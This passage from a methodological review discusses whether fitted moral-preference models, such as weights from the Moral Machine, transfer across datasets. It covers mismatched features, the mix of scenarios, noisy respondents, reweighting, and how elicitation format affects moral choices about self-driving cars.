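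The flexible methods had trouble mainly with unfamiliar lotteries, rather than unfamiliar people. Andrews and colleagues tested this with the 30 groups from a single study, conducted in 30 countries, which had used nearly the same 27 lotteries everywhere, so the groups differed mostly in their people. In this test, the models' transfer errors were indistinguishable. On the other two measures, the gap between prospect theory and the random forest narrowed but did not vanish.

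One of their examples shows why. A person values an even chance of 10 or nothing at 3. Expected utility theory can match this value with the right level of risk aversion, and a decision tree can match it by always predicting 3. A second lottery pays 20 with a probability of 10% and 10 otherwise, and someone values it at 11. Expected utility theory predicts just under 11 because it contains a rule that connects one lottery with another, while the tree still predicts 3.

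More varied training data helped the random forest. In three of the 44 groups, all the lotteries had the same pair of prizes, and the random forest did especially badly when Andrews and colleagues trained it on one of these groups. When they trained the models on three groups at a time, the random forest's range of errors shrank considerably, though the economic theories still transferred better.

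### A failure caused by noisy answers

The theories and the random forest were tested on new lotteries. Thomas and colleagues found a case in which much of the difficulty in prediction came from people's answers instead. They compared choices13k, the online dataset of choices between gambles, with CPC15, which other researchers had collected in laboratories at two Israeli universities. CPC15 has 446 participants and 150 pairs of gambles, while choices13k has 14,711 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, and over 13,000 pairs. The designers of choices13k had matched its interface and structure to the laboratory version as closely as possible.

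Thomas and colleagues trained neural networks to predict how often people would choose each gamble. CPC15 is too small to train a network on its own, so they first trained one on choices generated by a psychological model and then adjusted it to the real choices in CPC15. The table gives typical errors in percentage points, calculated from the mean squared errors they reported for test data.

| Network | Test gambles in CPC15 | Test gambles in choices13k |
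|---|---|---|
| Trained on laboratory choices | 7 | 17 |
| Trained on online choices | 14 | 11 |
| Trained on laboratory choices, with added noise | 12 | 12 |

Both of the first two networks did worse on data from outside their own datasets, even the one trained on the many gambles in the online dataset. The laboratory network didn't have difficulty with new data in general, since it was off by only 8 points on the test gambles of CPC18, a later dataset from the same two universities.

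To find the cause, Thomas and colleagues looked for features of the gambles that predicted where the two networks disagreed. The amounts and probabilities explained only 12% of the variation in a linear analysis. Adding features such as the difference in average payoff, and then others that psychologists devised, raised this to 58%. The best predictors all measured how much better one gamble was than the other. The networks disagreed more when one gamble was more clearly better, and the one trained online was always closer to an even split.

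The answers followed the same pattern. In nearly all pairs where one gamble was plainly better, laboratory participants chose it 84% to 100% of the time. Online participants chose it 62% to 97% of the time, which suggests that they chose less carefully rather than that they had different tastes.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea by keeping the laboratory network fixed and adding two sources of noise. In the adjusted model, some participants guess, and the rest follow the network's prediction after its log-odds are multiplied by a constant. In a logistic model, the log-odds correspond to the utility difference. The best fit had 27.6% of participants guessing and a constant of 0.62 for the rest. If 88% of laboratory participants would choose a gamble, the adjusted model predicts that 78% of the online participants who don't guess would choose it, and 70% of online participants overall.

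With these two numbers, the typical error on the online test gambles fell from 17 points to 12, close to the 11 points for the network trained on online choices. The same noise made predictions for the laboratory participants worse, as we would expect if they were more careful than the online participants.

This was a partial transfer, because Thomas and colleagues estimated both noise parameters from online training data. Shrinking predictions can also hide other kinds of error, as in the example with different trade-offs. The case for noise is strong mainly because the noise can be seen without any network in the pairs where one gamble is plainly better. The study doesn't establish why the online answers were noisier. Laboratory participants earned 45 shekels on average and online participants received 75 cents plus a bonus, but the groups also differed in who they were and where they took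 part.

Guessing is a worse problem for moral weights than a change of scale, because it distorts trade-offs. Suppose one preference corresponds to a utility difference of 3 and another to a difference of 0.5. If 27.6% of respondents guess, a logistic model fitted to all the answers will estimate the differences as about 1.6 and 0.36. The first preference is six times as strong as the second but will seem only 4.4 times as strong. A survey in which many respondents guess could therefore understate the strongest moral preferences relative to the weak ones, and rescaling the weights would not correct this.

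### What carries over to moral choice

The mathematics carries over directly because moral preference models use the same choice formulas. The findings about people are less certain to carry over, because neither Sivill nor Kim, Agrawal, Goel and their colleagues reported testing fitted weights on new moral choices without refitting.

The results on risky choice suggest that a simple model with moral features would lose less accuracy than a neural network when the scenarios change. Agrawal and colleagues' network was only about one percentage point more accurate than their 22-weight model on held-out Moral Machine choices, so a slightly larger loss would cancel its lead. But simple moral models may be less well founded than prospect theory, which economists have refined over decades.

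Smeele, Chorus and colleagues raise this concern about the weighted sum in *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics* (2023). They reviewed 277 studies, including 55 that used choice models in moral contexts or gave such models alternative decision rules. They argue that people often make moral decisions by following emotions or rules of thumb, and that they regard some trade-offs as taboo. A weighted sum fitted to such choices is a compromise suited to the survey's particular scenarios. In the German trials, for example, the estimated value of an additional man depended on group size, so any single estimate could fail on new dilemmas even with the same respondents.

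Smeele and colleagues see clear potential in machine learning, partly because it has predicted choices more accurately than traditional models. In Andrews and colleagues' data, however, higher accuracy in one group was little guide to accuracy in others. It would be sensible to require a test on a second dataset before replacing a weighted sum with a neural network in health policy.

Researchers also can't assume they know which moral dataset is noisier. Thomas and colleagues compared Mechanical Turk with a laboratory, but the Moral Machine, like Mechanical Turk, is an unsupervised website. In Agrawal and colleagues' follow-up on saving a criminal or a homeless person instead of a dog, the paid Mechanical Turk workers' answers were further from an even split than the Moral Machine visitors' answers.

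A more basic limitation is the number of datasets. Andrews and colleagues prove that if a new dataset is like a random draw from the same population of datasets, its transfer error will be no higher than the largest one observed so far with a probability of at least

(n − 1) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of existing datasets and researchers fit the model to one at a time. With only the Moral Machine and the German experiment, the guarantee is one third. Reaching 90% would take 19 datasets. Researchers could get there quickly by treating each country on the Moral Machine as a dataset, but they would then be forecasting how well the weights transfer to another country's visitors to the same website. The forecast would not cover a driving simulator or a written survey.

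A first test with frozen weights could still use the German data. Moral Machine weights apply without further assumptions to six of the 24 trials: the three with one man against a group, and the three that compare a child, a standing adult and an old man. Using the published share of drivers who chose each option as the prediction would give a log loss of about 0.30 on these trials. No model that makes the same prediction for every driver can do better, so this figure could serve as the denominator of the normalized transfer error. The other 18 trials involve a kneeling man, a pavement or the driver's own death, and a team would have to decide what, if anything, the weights imply about those.

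## When the scenarios and features of two datasets do not match

When a model's weights or accuracy change on a second dataset, the scenarios are the first thing to check, because the two datasets may describe different things. Finding out requires only a careful reading of how each team built its dilemmas, not new data.

The differences can be large. In *Learning Individual and Collective Priorities over Moral Dilemmas*, Mohsin, Kang and colleagues asked 673 people on Mechanical Turk to imagine a plane that is about to crash with only one life jacket left. Participants ranked the passengers by who should get it in 17 scenarios: 12 with two passengers, four with three and one with four. The table compares this Life Jacket dataset with the two datasets used by Sivill and by Kim and colleagues.

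| | Moral Machine | German driving study | Life Jacket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose which group survives | Steer into one lane or the other | Rank two to four people |
| People on each side | One to five | One to seven | Always one |
| Age | Baby, child, adult, elderly | Boy, man, old man | 5 to 72 years |
| Gender | Male and female | Male only | Male and female |
| Status | Homeless person, executive and others | None | Low, middle or high income |
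| Body | Large, average, athletic | Standing or kneeling | Great health to terminally ill |
| Rules | Traffic signals | Pavement | None |
| Dependents | None | None | Zero to five |
| Outcome | Certain death | Collision | Stated chances of survival |

The difference between choosing and ranking is the easiest to deal with, because the logistic formula extends to more than two options:

P(A ranked first) = e^(U_A) / (e^(U_A) + e^(U_B) + e^(U_C) + …)

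A child with a utility of 1.5 would come first against two adults with 1.0 each about 45% of the time. Applying the formula again without the winner gives the probabilities for second place. Weights fitted to pairs can therefore predict rankings, if adding a third passenger doesn't change the odds between the other two.

Mohsin and colleagues instead split each ranking into pairs, which gives 30 per person. Pairs from the same ranking are not independent, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. If the first two pairs are in the training data and the third is in the test data, the test is too easy. Keeping all the pairs from one ranking in the same set avoids this.

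### Features that one dataset lacks

The Life Jacket data doesn't include dogs or red lights, so it can't be used to check the Moral Machine's weights for them. Leaving a feature that affects the choices out of the model is a more serious problem, because it changes the other weights. How they change depends on whether the features are correlated.

Suppose people give a child a bonus of 0.5, and in each dilemma a traffic signal favours either the child or the adult by 1, equally often. The true utility difference is then 1.5 in half of the dilemmas and −0.5 in the rest, so people save the child 82% and 38% of the time. The average is 60%, so a model without signals fitted to these choices gives a bonus of 0.40. The same omission reduces a weight of 1 to 0.80. Both weights shrink by about a fifth and their ratio stays about the same, so the result looks as if people had answered less consistently.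 The Moral Machine randomises signals separately from age, so leaving them out of a model should shrink the weight for age in roughly this way.

In the Life Jacket data, age is tied to other features. To avoid implausible passengers, Mohsin and colleagues gave children under 15 no dependents and never a high income, and gave people over 65 at most three dependents. They drew the remaining values at random, so adults up to 65 have 2.5 dependents on average. Suppose respondents add 0.5 to a passenger's score for being a child and 0.2 for each dependent. A child and the average adult up to 65 then gain the same amount. A team that dropped "dependents" to match the Moral Machine's features would conclude that these respondents don't care whether they save a child or an adult.

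It is safer to keep "dependents" in the model and leave its weight out of the comparison. The alternative is to use only pairs in which both passengers have the same number of dependents, since anything the options share cancels out. That requires fewer assumptions but leaves much less data. If the values were evenly spread, only one pair in 72, or about 280 of the 20,190, would match on dependents, health and income together, and the passengers in those pairs would still differ in their chances of survival.

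Awad and colleagues had to solve the same problem within the Moral Machine. Passengers can't cross illegally, so every lawbreaker is a pedestrian, and comparing all pedestrians with all passengers would mix the effect of being a pedestrian with the effect of breaking the law. They therefore compared the two groups only in dilemmas without crossing signals.

### One label with several meanings

Two datasets can also use the same name for different features. A child in the German simulator was a smaller figure on the road, which is why the experiment included a kneeling adult of the same height. The Life Jacket survey gives a child's age as a number in a description, so the size of the figure can't affect the answer.

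"Young" is ambiguous even within the Moral Machine. Its age dilemmas set children against adults, children against the elderly, and adults against the elderly. The published effect compares the younger side with the older one, so a man counts as young in some dilemmas and old in others. A model whose age feature covers only boys and girls would measure a different effect, even if it used the same answers.

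Other labels match even less well. The Life Jacket feature closest to the Moral Machine's "fitness" is health, but having less than three years to live is very different from being large rather than athletic. Having a low income is also much milder than being "homeless".

Respondents may also fail to recognise what a picture shows. Visitors to the Moral Machine could click for a written description of the characters, and Awad and colleagues found larger effects among those who did. The effects had the same directions and almost the same order of size. The difference may be because some of the other visitors missed details such as a character's profession, although people who ask for a description may also be more careful. A second survey that describes the characters in words could therefore produce a larger weight for doctors even if its respondents don't value doctors more.

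Researchers sometimes change the labels on purpose. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses a version of the Moral Machine data that removes some attributes and merges others, for example by putting all humans in a single category, "person". The weight of a merged category depends on who is in it. If an adult counts 1 and a child 1.5, "person" will get a weight of about 1.25 in a dataset where half the characters are children, and 1.0 in one with no children.

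### The mix of easy and hard scenarios

Accuracy can change even when the features match perfectly. Suppose people agree 95% of the time on easy dilemmas, such as a human against a cat, and 60% of the time on hard ones. A model that makes the same prediction for everybody can do no better than always predict the majority choice. Its best possible accuracy is

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%

with an even mix, and

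0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%

when four dilemmas in five are easy. The people and their preferences are identical in both cases. A team that refitted the model and saw its accuracy rise by ten points might credit a better prior or a more serious laboratory setting, when only the questions had changed.

Predicting the majority choice is right about 80% of the time in the 21 German trials with published percentages. Leaving out the six self-sacrifice trials raises this to 86%, with the same drivers.

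The Life Jacket dilemmas are among the harder ones to predict. Mohsin and colleagues generated 5,000 passengers at random, so two passengers usually differ in several features at once, whereas most Moral Machine dilemmas isolate one contrast. They think random combinations represent real situations better, and they hoped to capture how features depend on one another. Their models, fitted separately to each participant, correctly predicted the choice in only 62% to 65% of held-out pairs. A small neural network was the most accurate, and the least accurate was a rule that compares two passengers on the most important feature and moves to the next feature only if they tie.

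The life jacket dilemmas were harder and the models had few answers to learn from, so these figures are not evidence that people's choices about life jackets are less orderly than their choices about cars. The larger of the two neural networks correctly predicted 90% of its training pairs, which means it had mostly memorised them. Reporting accuracy separately for each type of dilemma is a better way to compare two datasets than giving one overall figure.

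### Average effects depend on how the scenarios were generated

The Moral Machine's average effects, such as the 49-point preference for sparing the young, also depend on the mix of scenarios. In the site's entirely random dilemmas, replacing a lone adult with a girl raises the chance of sparing that character by only 15 points. Part of the gap arises because the baseline here is an adult rather than an elderly person. The other side of the dilemma also differs, because age dilemmas have equal numbers on both sides, while a lone girl in a random dilemma may face five people.

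With the invented weights of 1 for a person and an extra 0.5 for a child, the effect of replacing a lone adult with a child depends on the size of the group on the other side, even though the child's extra weight stays the same. Against one adult, the replacement raises the chance of rescue from 50% to 62%, or by 12 percentage points. Against five adults, it raises the chance from 1.8% to 2.9%, or by about one point. If the other side is equally likely to have any number of adults from one to five, the average effect is 7 points.

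Awad and colleagues point out a similar dependence in their own design. A difference of 49 points means that the younger side survives 74.5% of the time and the older side 25.5%. Adding an equal number of dilemmas with young people on both sides, or old people on both sides, would change the overall figures to 62.25% and 37.75%, because each group survives half the time in these dilemmas. The difference would fall to 24.5 points. The researchers expect such dilemmas to halve five of their nine effects and increase three others, those for swerving, legality and being a pedestrian. They had recently added a few to the website but left them out of the main results to keep the interpretation consistent.

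De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, give the general rule. Conjoint analysis is the survey method behind these averages, in which people choose between options whose features the researchers have combined at random. Simplified, the average effect of a feature is

average effect = sum over scenarios of (effect in that scenario × share of that scenario)

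The shares of the scenarios matter only when the feature interacts with others, so that its effect differs between scenarios. They matter more the further the survey's mix is from the mix of interest. In a logistic model, features interact in this sense even when their utilities are added together, as the example with five adults shows.

Researchers seldom think about how often each feature should appear. De la Cuesta and colleagues reviewed conjoint studies in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% gave every combination of features the same probability. In one such study, by Ono and Burden, 1,583 people chose between invented political candidates. Being a woman made practically no difference to a congressional candidate's chances (−0.09 percentage points). But two thirds of the invented Republicans were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with three of the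 296 Republicans in Congress.

When de la Cuesta and colleagues used the characteristics of real legislators, being a woman lowered support for Republican congressional candidates by 2.0 points and raised it for Democratic ones by 5.7 points. The results for presidential candidates hardly changed, because gender interacted little with the other features. The congressional figures come from experiments simulated with a model of the original answers, so their precision is partly artificial. The advantage for female Democrats, estimated directly from those answers for both offices together, was 2.8 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 5.9. The study shows clearly that the mix of characteristics can matter, but how much it matters for women in politics is less certain.

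The same caution applies to simulations that use moral weights. To measure how far countries agree with a policy, Dong and colleagues generate 10,000 dilemmas by drawing 24 numbers for each outcome at random between −1 and 1. An outcome can therefore include a negative or fractional number of doctors, which is impossible in a real dilemma. The simulation counts a country as approving a policy if the policy's choices match the country's in more than half of the dilemmas about which the country has a strong opinion. These approvals could change if the dilemmas resembled those on the website.

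If a fitted choice model's utility formula is correct, its weights don't depend on the mix of scenarios, which is a good reason to compare trade-offs instead of average effects. With a wrong formula, the weights do depend on the mix, as the German drivers' apparent value for an additional man did.

### Reweighting to a common mix

When two datasets contain the same types of scenario in different proportions, researchers can correct for this by giving each answer a weight:

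weight of an answer = share of its scenario type in the target mix / share in the data

Weighting the answers can show what the evenly mixed survey above would have found if four in five of its dilemmas had been easy. Each easy answer counts 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 times and each hard one 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 times. The best possible accuracy then rises from 77.5% to 88%, the same as in the survey with mostly easy dilemmas. Awad and colleagues used this kind of weighting because they had shown dilemmas without traffic signals more often than dilemmas with them.

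Reweighting makes the estimates less precise, since some answers now count for little. De la Cuesta and colleagues measure the loss with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With 500 answers to easy dilemmas and 500 to hard ones, weights of 1.6 and 0.4 make the survey only as informative as one with about 735 equally weighted answers (1,000² / 1,360). Reweighting in the other direction, from mostly easy dilemmas to an even mix, leaves the equivalent of 640. The loss grows quickly when many features differ, which is why de la Cuesta and colleagues recommend building the target mix into a new survey. Reweighting also can't supply a missing scenario, so no weighting of the German trials can show how drivers would treat a doctor.

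### Sivill's test on 20 varied dilemmas

Sometimes the scenarios have so little in common that it is difficult to write down their features. Sivill had this difficulty after refitting the model to the German data, when testing it on moral dilemmas that ranged from coma patients to bear attacks. Hayakawa, Tannenbaum and colleagues had used these dilemmas in *Thinking more or feeling less?* to study why people are more willing to kill one person to save five when they answer in a foreign language. Sivill reports 224 participants, about as many as in one of the study's six experiments, but doesn't identify the experiment.

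In the first two experiments, each participant judged 20 dilemmas, made up of ten stories in two versions each. In one story, a time traveller can kill the young Hitler to prevent the Second World War. In the other version, the traveller can kill a man who will one day kidnap a child and release her for a ransom. Participants said whether each act was appropriate.

It is hard to find features that suit every story in such a set. If "lives saved" is a count, its value is in the tens of millions for the Hitler story and zero for the kidnapping, and a model with a weight of 1 per life would predict that everybody kills Hitler. If it is a yes-or-no feature, preventing a world war counts the same as saving one person. The Moral Machine's feature map would not fit the time-travel story, but it would almost fit one in which a driver can avoid a mother and child only by hitting an old lady or a group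 of schoolchildren.

Sivill designed the features by hand and tried different numbers of them. Accuracy rose with up to seven features, then fell. With eleven, the sampler did not converge (its draws never settled into a stable distribution), so the weights were unusable. Accuracy also varied with the particular features chosen. Sivill attributes these problems to sparse features, which are zero in most of the dilemmas, and rightly doesn't conclude that seven features are enough to describe people's moral preferences.

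Sparse features are a plausible explanation because the participants all judged the same small set of dilemmas. More participants would make the 20 approval rates more precise, but they could not separate the weights of two features that always occur together. With eleven features, the model also has to estimate 55 correlations, compared with 21 for seven features. Kim and colleagues fitted a model with 18 features, but their dilemmas differed from person to person. Their estimation method can also return an answer when the data barely determine one.

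With enough varied dilemmas, the number of features hardly affects accuracy. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* reduced a model of Moral Machine decisions from 1,562 features to 181 in 14 rounds, and the model's accuracy stayed between 75.7% and 75.9%. Sivill's limit of seven features therefore probably reflects the small set of dilemmas more than anything about morality.

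### Choosing the feature map after seeing the data

Sivill's test also shows how much freedom a researcher has in choosing features. There are over a million ways to assign a yes-or-no feature to 20 dilemmas, and one of them marks exactly the acts that most participants approved of. A model with this single feature would predict the majority answer every time, and no model that makes the same prediction for everybody could beat it on those answers. It would do about as well on held-out answers, because the same 20 dilemmas appear in both the training and held-out data. But it could not predict the answers to a 21st dilemma.

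Adding and replacing features until accuracy stops rising risks fitting the features to answers the researcher has already seen. A stricter test holds out entire dilemmas, and keeps both versions of a story together. The researcher then has to assign features to the held-out dilemmas without knowing how people answered them.

One way to choose features beforehand is to ask people what matters to them. Mohsin and colleagues had participants rate the importance of each Life Jacket feature. When they ranked the features by these ratings and compared passengers on one feature at a time, they predicted 65% of a person's choices, while the best-fitting order predicted 80%. They conclude that preferences are probably better learned from dilemmas than from ratings.

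The comparison favors the best-fitting order over the ratings, because that order was selected from 645,120 possibilities and then scored on the same choices used to select it. The possibilities covered every order of the seven features and both preferred directions for each. With the ratings, the order was fixed and only the 128 combinations of directions were left open. Rules of this type that a computer learned from the choices predicted just 62% of held-out pairs, so the ratings may be about as good a guide as the choices when there are only 30 pairs per person.

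### A procedure for comparing two datasets

Mohsin and colleagues suggest collecting similar data on several related dilemmas and testing how well models transfer between them. Whoever does this, or compares datasets that already exist, could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the feature map before looking at the new answers. Define each feature in writing, including borderline cases such as whether an adult facing an elderly person counts as young. For dilemmas told as stories, have two people assign the features independently and see where they disagree.
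2. Compare weights only for features that both datasets have and that mean the same thing in each. Keep the other features in the model if they vary, so that the shared weights don't absorb their effects.
3. Look for scenarios that occur in both datasets, such as one child against one adult with no traffic signals, and compare the percentages directly. This needs no model, so a poor choice of features can't affect it.
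4. Reweight both datasets to the same mix of scenario types before comparing average effects or overall accuracy, and report the effective sample size. If only a few dozen effective answers remain, the datasets overlap too little to show whether the result repeats.

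## Telling a difference in people from a difference in how they were asked

Even after a team matches the scenarios and features of two datasets, the results may differ because different people answered or because the researchers obtained the answers differently. The way researchers obtain moral choices is called elicitation, and it includes the wording, the medium, the time limit and the answers allowed. The Moral Machine and the German driving study differ in both participants and elicitation, so if their participants weigh a child's life differently, nobody can tell from these two datasets alone whether the people or the method is responsible.

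### Changing one thing at a time

A third dataset can help if it shares its people with one of the datasets and its method with the other. Suppose the bonus for a child is worth 0.8 of a person among website visitors and 0.3 of a person among students in a driving simulator. A researcher then puts the website's questions to students from the same pool and gets 0.7. The original difference splits into two parts:

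0.8 − 0.3 = (0.8 − 0.7) + (0.7 − 0.3)

The people account for 0.1 and the method for 0.4. This split assumes the simulator affects both groups equally, which the researcher can check by putting website visitors in the simulator too. If the visitors' bonus is 0.4 there, the assumption holds. If it stays at 0.8, the simulator changes only the students' answers, so neither cause accounts for a fixed share of the difference.

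It is easier to isolate the effect of how people were asked than the effect of who they are. Researchers can recruit from one pool and randomly assign people to question formats, so that the people in each group differ only by chance. Age and nationality can't be assigned, so to compare people, researchers have to ask different groups the same questions in the same way.

Follow-up studies often change both the people and how they are asked. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* tested its predictions on Mechanical Turk workers, and the difference between saving a criminal and saving another human shrank. The workers were different people from the website's users, and they each judged 28 dilemmas instead of the website's 13. Five of the 28 were attention checks, in which the car could spare everybody, and the researchers excluded anyone who chose more than once to kill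 everybody. The smaller difference could come from the workers, the longer session or the exclusions.

### Text, rendered scenes and headsets

Sütfeld and colleagues isolated the effect of the medium in two experiments. In each trial, the participant chose which of two obstacles on the road to spare. The obstacles in the first experiment were people of different ages and genders, as well as animals. Each of the 85 participants judged 20 pairs in a rendered three-dimensional scene and 20 pairs as text on a grey background. Of these participants, 43 were randomly assigned to wear a headset and had about four seconds to answer, while the other 42 used an ordinary screen with no time limit.

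In the second experiment, all 93 participants wore headsets and judged only people. They saw both text and rendered scenes, sometimes with about four seconds to answer and sometimes with 1.2 to 1.6.

In both experiments, participants saved children about 90% of the time, women and girls about 60% and elderly people about 10%. The fitted weights were also similar:

| Feature | First experiment | Second experiment |
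|---|---|---|
| Young | 9.5 | 8.1 |
| Elderly | −7.4 | −6.9 |
| Female | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The trade-offs barely changed. Being young counted 3.2 times as much as being female in the first experiment and 3.1 times as much in the second. This is good evidence that the results repeat, though both samples were mainly students in the same city.

The format changed how much participants valued the elderly. In the second experiment, the weight for an elderly person was 4.6 higher in rendered scenes than in text, with a 95% interval from 3.0 to 6.3. The difference in the first experiment was also positive, at 1.8, but inconclusive. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that the word "elderly" may draw more attention to age by reducing a person to that one attribute. But some participants said they needed longer to tell the elderly figures from the adults, so they may have seen the elderly figures as younger.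 Captioning the rendered figures would help to decide between these explanations.

The utility difference could shift by 4.6 while saving rates hardly moved, because the logistic curve is nearly flat when preferences are strong. For example, a utility difference of 6.9 gives a 99.9% probability of sparing the adult, and reducing it by 4.6 still leaves a probability of 91%.

The very short time limit instead reduced the weight for the young by 3.0, the penalty for the elderly by 2.5 and the weight for females by about 1.0, although the last estimate is uncertain. Each reduction is between 36% and 38% of the corresponding overall weight. A change of scale would shrink the weights in proportion like this, so participants in a hurry probably made the same trade-offs with more noise. Sütfeld and colleagues also find greater randomness plausible, but they can't tell whether people pressed the wrong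 key, misjudged a figure's age or had too little time to think.

Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that text and virtual reality seem to measure very similar things. Their data support this well for the direction and order of the preferences. The comparison between headset and screen is weaker, partly because the time limit changed along with the equipment. The difference between headset and screen in the weight for the elderly could be anywhere from −0.9 to 5.0, so the experiment can't rule out a shift as large as the one between text and rendered scenes. The time limit probably made little difference, since people without one gave 72% to 82% of their answers within the time allowed to the headset group.

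Results from traffic dilemmas may not extend to other moral dilemmas. Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, reviewed 29 papers and found much larger gaps between virtual reality and surveys for the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a man to his death. In one pair of experiments, 70% and 63% of participants pushed him in virtual reality, but 20% and 10% gave the corresponding answer in a survey. Participants in virtual reality acted, while survey participants judged an action, so the question changed along with the medium. Sütfeld and colleagues asked for the same choice in every format, which may be one reason their differences were smaller.

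### Adding an option to treat people equally

Changing the permitted answers can affect people's choices far more than switching from text to pictures. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked people how companies should program self-driving cars. One group had two options, such as killing elderly people to save children or the reverse. Another group could also choose to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally". The study assigned people to the groups at random, so this comparison isolates the effect of the extra option.

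The American and British samples roughly matched their countries' populations in age, gender and ethnicity, and the analysis included answers from 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons. When respondents could choose only between saving women and saving men, 87.7% chose women, but when they could also choose to treat the two equally, 97.9% did. Equal treatment, when offered, was the most common answer on every question except whether to save more lives or fewer.

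The exclusions may have inflated these shares slightly. Bigman and Gray dropped 647 people who failed at least one attention check, and one check asked whether equal treatment had been among the options. People who had chosen equal treatment were probably more likely to remember that it was an option. But this can't explain a result as lopsided as 97.9%.

If everyone who wanted equal treatment had tossed a coin when forced to choose, at most 51% of the two-option group would have saved women. In fact 87.7% did, so most people have a leaning they will act on when they must, even though they would rather the car ignored gender.

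A choice model can represent this. With two options, 87.7% implies a utility of about 2.0 for saving women, if saving men has a utility of zero. When equal treatment is added as a third option, it needs a utility of about 5.9 in the logistic formula to get 97.9% of the answers. The gender weight is still 2.0, but it only determines how the remaining 2% of people divide between saving women and saving men. A second survey with two options could reproduce that weight exactly and still give a misleading picture of what people want a car to do.

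Bigman and Gray ran two further studies with American online panels. In one, 843 people could choose a car that decided whom to save without considering personal features. For gender, 92.6% chose this option, as did 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for social status, but 53.1% wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law. In the other study, 89.9% of 993 people preferred a car that considered only circumstances, such as the number of people, over one that also considered personal features. This result is weaker evidence about any particular feature, because the car that considered personal features used age, gender and status together, so someone who wanted to spare children but objected to using gender and status would have rejected it.

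### Does the Moral Machine team's reply succeed?

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues argue that visitors to the Moral Machine could already show that they wanted to ignore age. Every dilemma varied at least two features, so visitors could decide based on another one, and if millions had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared. This argument is weak, because Bigman and Gray's forced-choice group shows that people who would choose equal treatment don't ignore a feature when equal treatment isn't an option.

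The objection about wording is stronger. The first two options in Bigman and Gray's main study mention killing, while "treat equally" sounds pleasant. The car would still kill someone under that option. Awad and colleagues point out that when Bigman and Gray reworded it, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. However, the main study recruited Americans and Britons through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and the reworded study recruited only Americans through Mechanical Turk. Some of the fall could therefore be due to the difference in participants.

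The reply also presents new data from a page that visitors could open after their 13 dilemmas, which had a slider for each of nine preferences. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, so leaving it in the middle meant treating them equally. The data cover 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, over 99% of those who saw the page.

Most users set the sliders for species, number of lives, age and lawfulness away from the middle, and the answers clearly favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers against pedestrians, the most common answer was to favour neither side. The same was true of social status, even though responses to the same website's dilemmas had shown a preference for people of higher status.

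These sliders were not a fully neutral test, because each one started at an estimate of the user's preference based on the earlier forced choices. A user who had saved mostly children had to drag the age slider back to an unlabelled midpoint to express no preference. People tend to adjust too little from a suggested value, and they may also want to appear consistent. Awad and colleagues partly address this by plotting separately the users who moved each slider, but those users also started from the estimates. Bigman and Gray's survey also used different respondents and a different method, so comparing it with the sliders can't establish that wording caused the high share for equality.

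Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) provide better evidence about age in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*. They argue that "equal" treatment specifies what a car should ignore but not what it should do. A car that always stays on course and a car that chooses at random both ignore gender, but a woman in the first car's path has no chance of survival, while the second car gives her an even chance. They therefore spelled out the third option as staying on course, choosing at random or alternating between the two kinds of victim, and described the resulting deaths.

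All 102 participants answered every version. They chose the impartial option 89.5% of the time when the people differed in gender, 73.5% when the choice was between a doctor and a homeless person, and 41.2% when it was between a child and an elderly person. In the other 58.8% of age questions, they saved the child. Participants chose the impartial option 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random, and 61% when it meant alternating.

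Paulo and colleagues contrast the 41.2% with the 77.3% who chose equality between young and old in Bigman and Gray's main study. The gap is far too large to be chance, but the studies differed in their samples as well as their wording. The 41.2% also comes from only 102 people, so it is uncertain whether most of the population would reject an impartial rule for age.

The reply is right that the preference for sparing the young can persist when people have a way to reject it, and that the wording of the alternative probably matters a lot. But on gender, fitness and status, the slider results match Bigman and Gray's, so the reply does not show that the Moral Machine's results on those features describe how people want cars to behave.

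### Imagining oneself as the passenger or the pedestrian

People also answer differently when they imagine a different role. According to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, three of the Moral Machine's researchers had earlier asked nearly 2,000 people about self-driving cars. The participants thought a car should value passengers and pedestrians equally, but would rather buy one that put its passengers first.

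Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, adapted the Moral Machine's pictures for seven studies designed to replicate it. Six ran online in the United States and one in a Danish laboratory. In the simplest dilemma, the car had to kill one passenger or one pedestrian. Participants usually sacrificed the passenger, even when they imagined being the passenger themselves. They chose to kill the pedestrian 32% of the time when imagining themselves as the passenger, 23% as the pedestrian and 31% as an observer.

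That first study also varied how long participants had to decide. Those with five seconds chose to kill the pedestrian 21.5% of the time, compared with 36.5% for those with 30 seconds. But the software didn't enforce the limits, so Frank and colleagues removed people who took more than seven seconds in the fast group or less than seven in the slow group. This removed a quarter of the sample and undid some of the randomisation. Someone who is certain that the pedestrian should live may answer quickly whatever the limit, and would then be kept in the fast group but removed from the slow one. Part of the apparent effect of time pressure could therefore come from differences between the people left in each group.

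The Danish study avoided this problem by enforcing the time limits and keeping every participant. Its 128 participants each judged 28 dilemmas from all three perspectives. Time pressure still made them less willing to kill pedestrians, but the effect was less than half as large in the logistic model. The table gives other results from the study as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of killing the pedestrian double. The natural logarithm of an odds ratio is the corresponding weight.

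| Change | Odds ratio for killing the pedestrian | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Two passengers instead of one | 2.24 | 0.81 |
| Four passengers instead of one | 4.59 | 1.52 |
| A child among the passengers | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| The pedestrian crosses on red | 3.63 | 1.29 |
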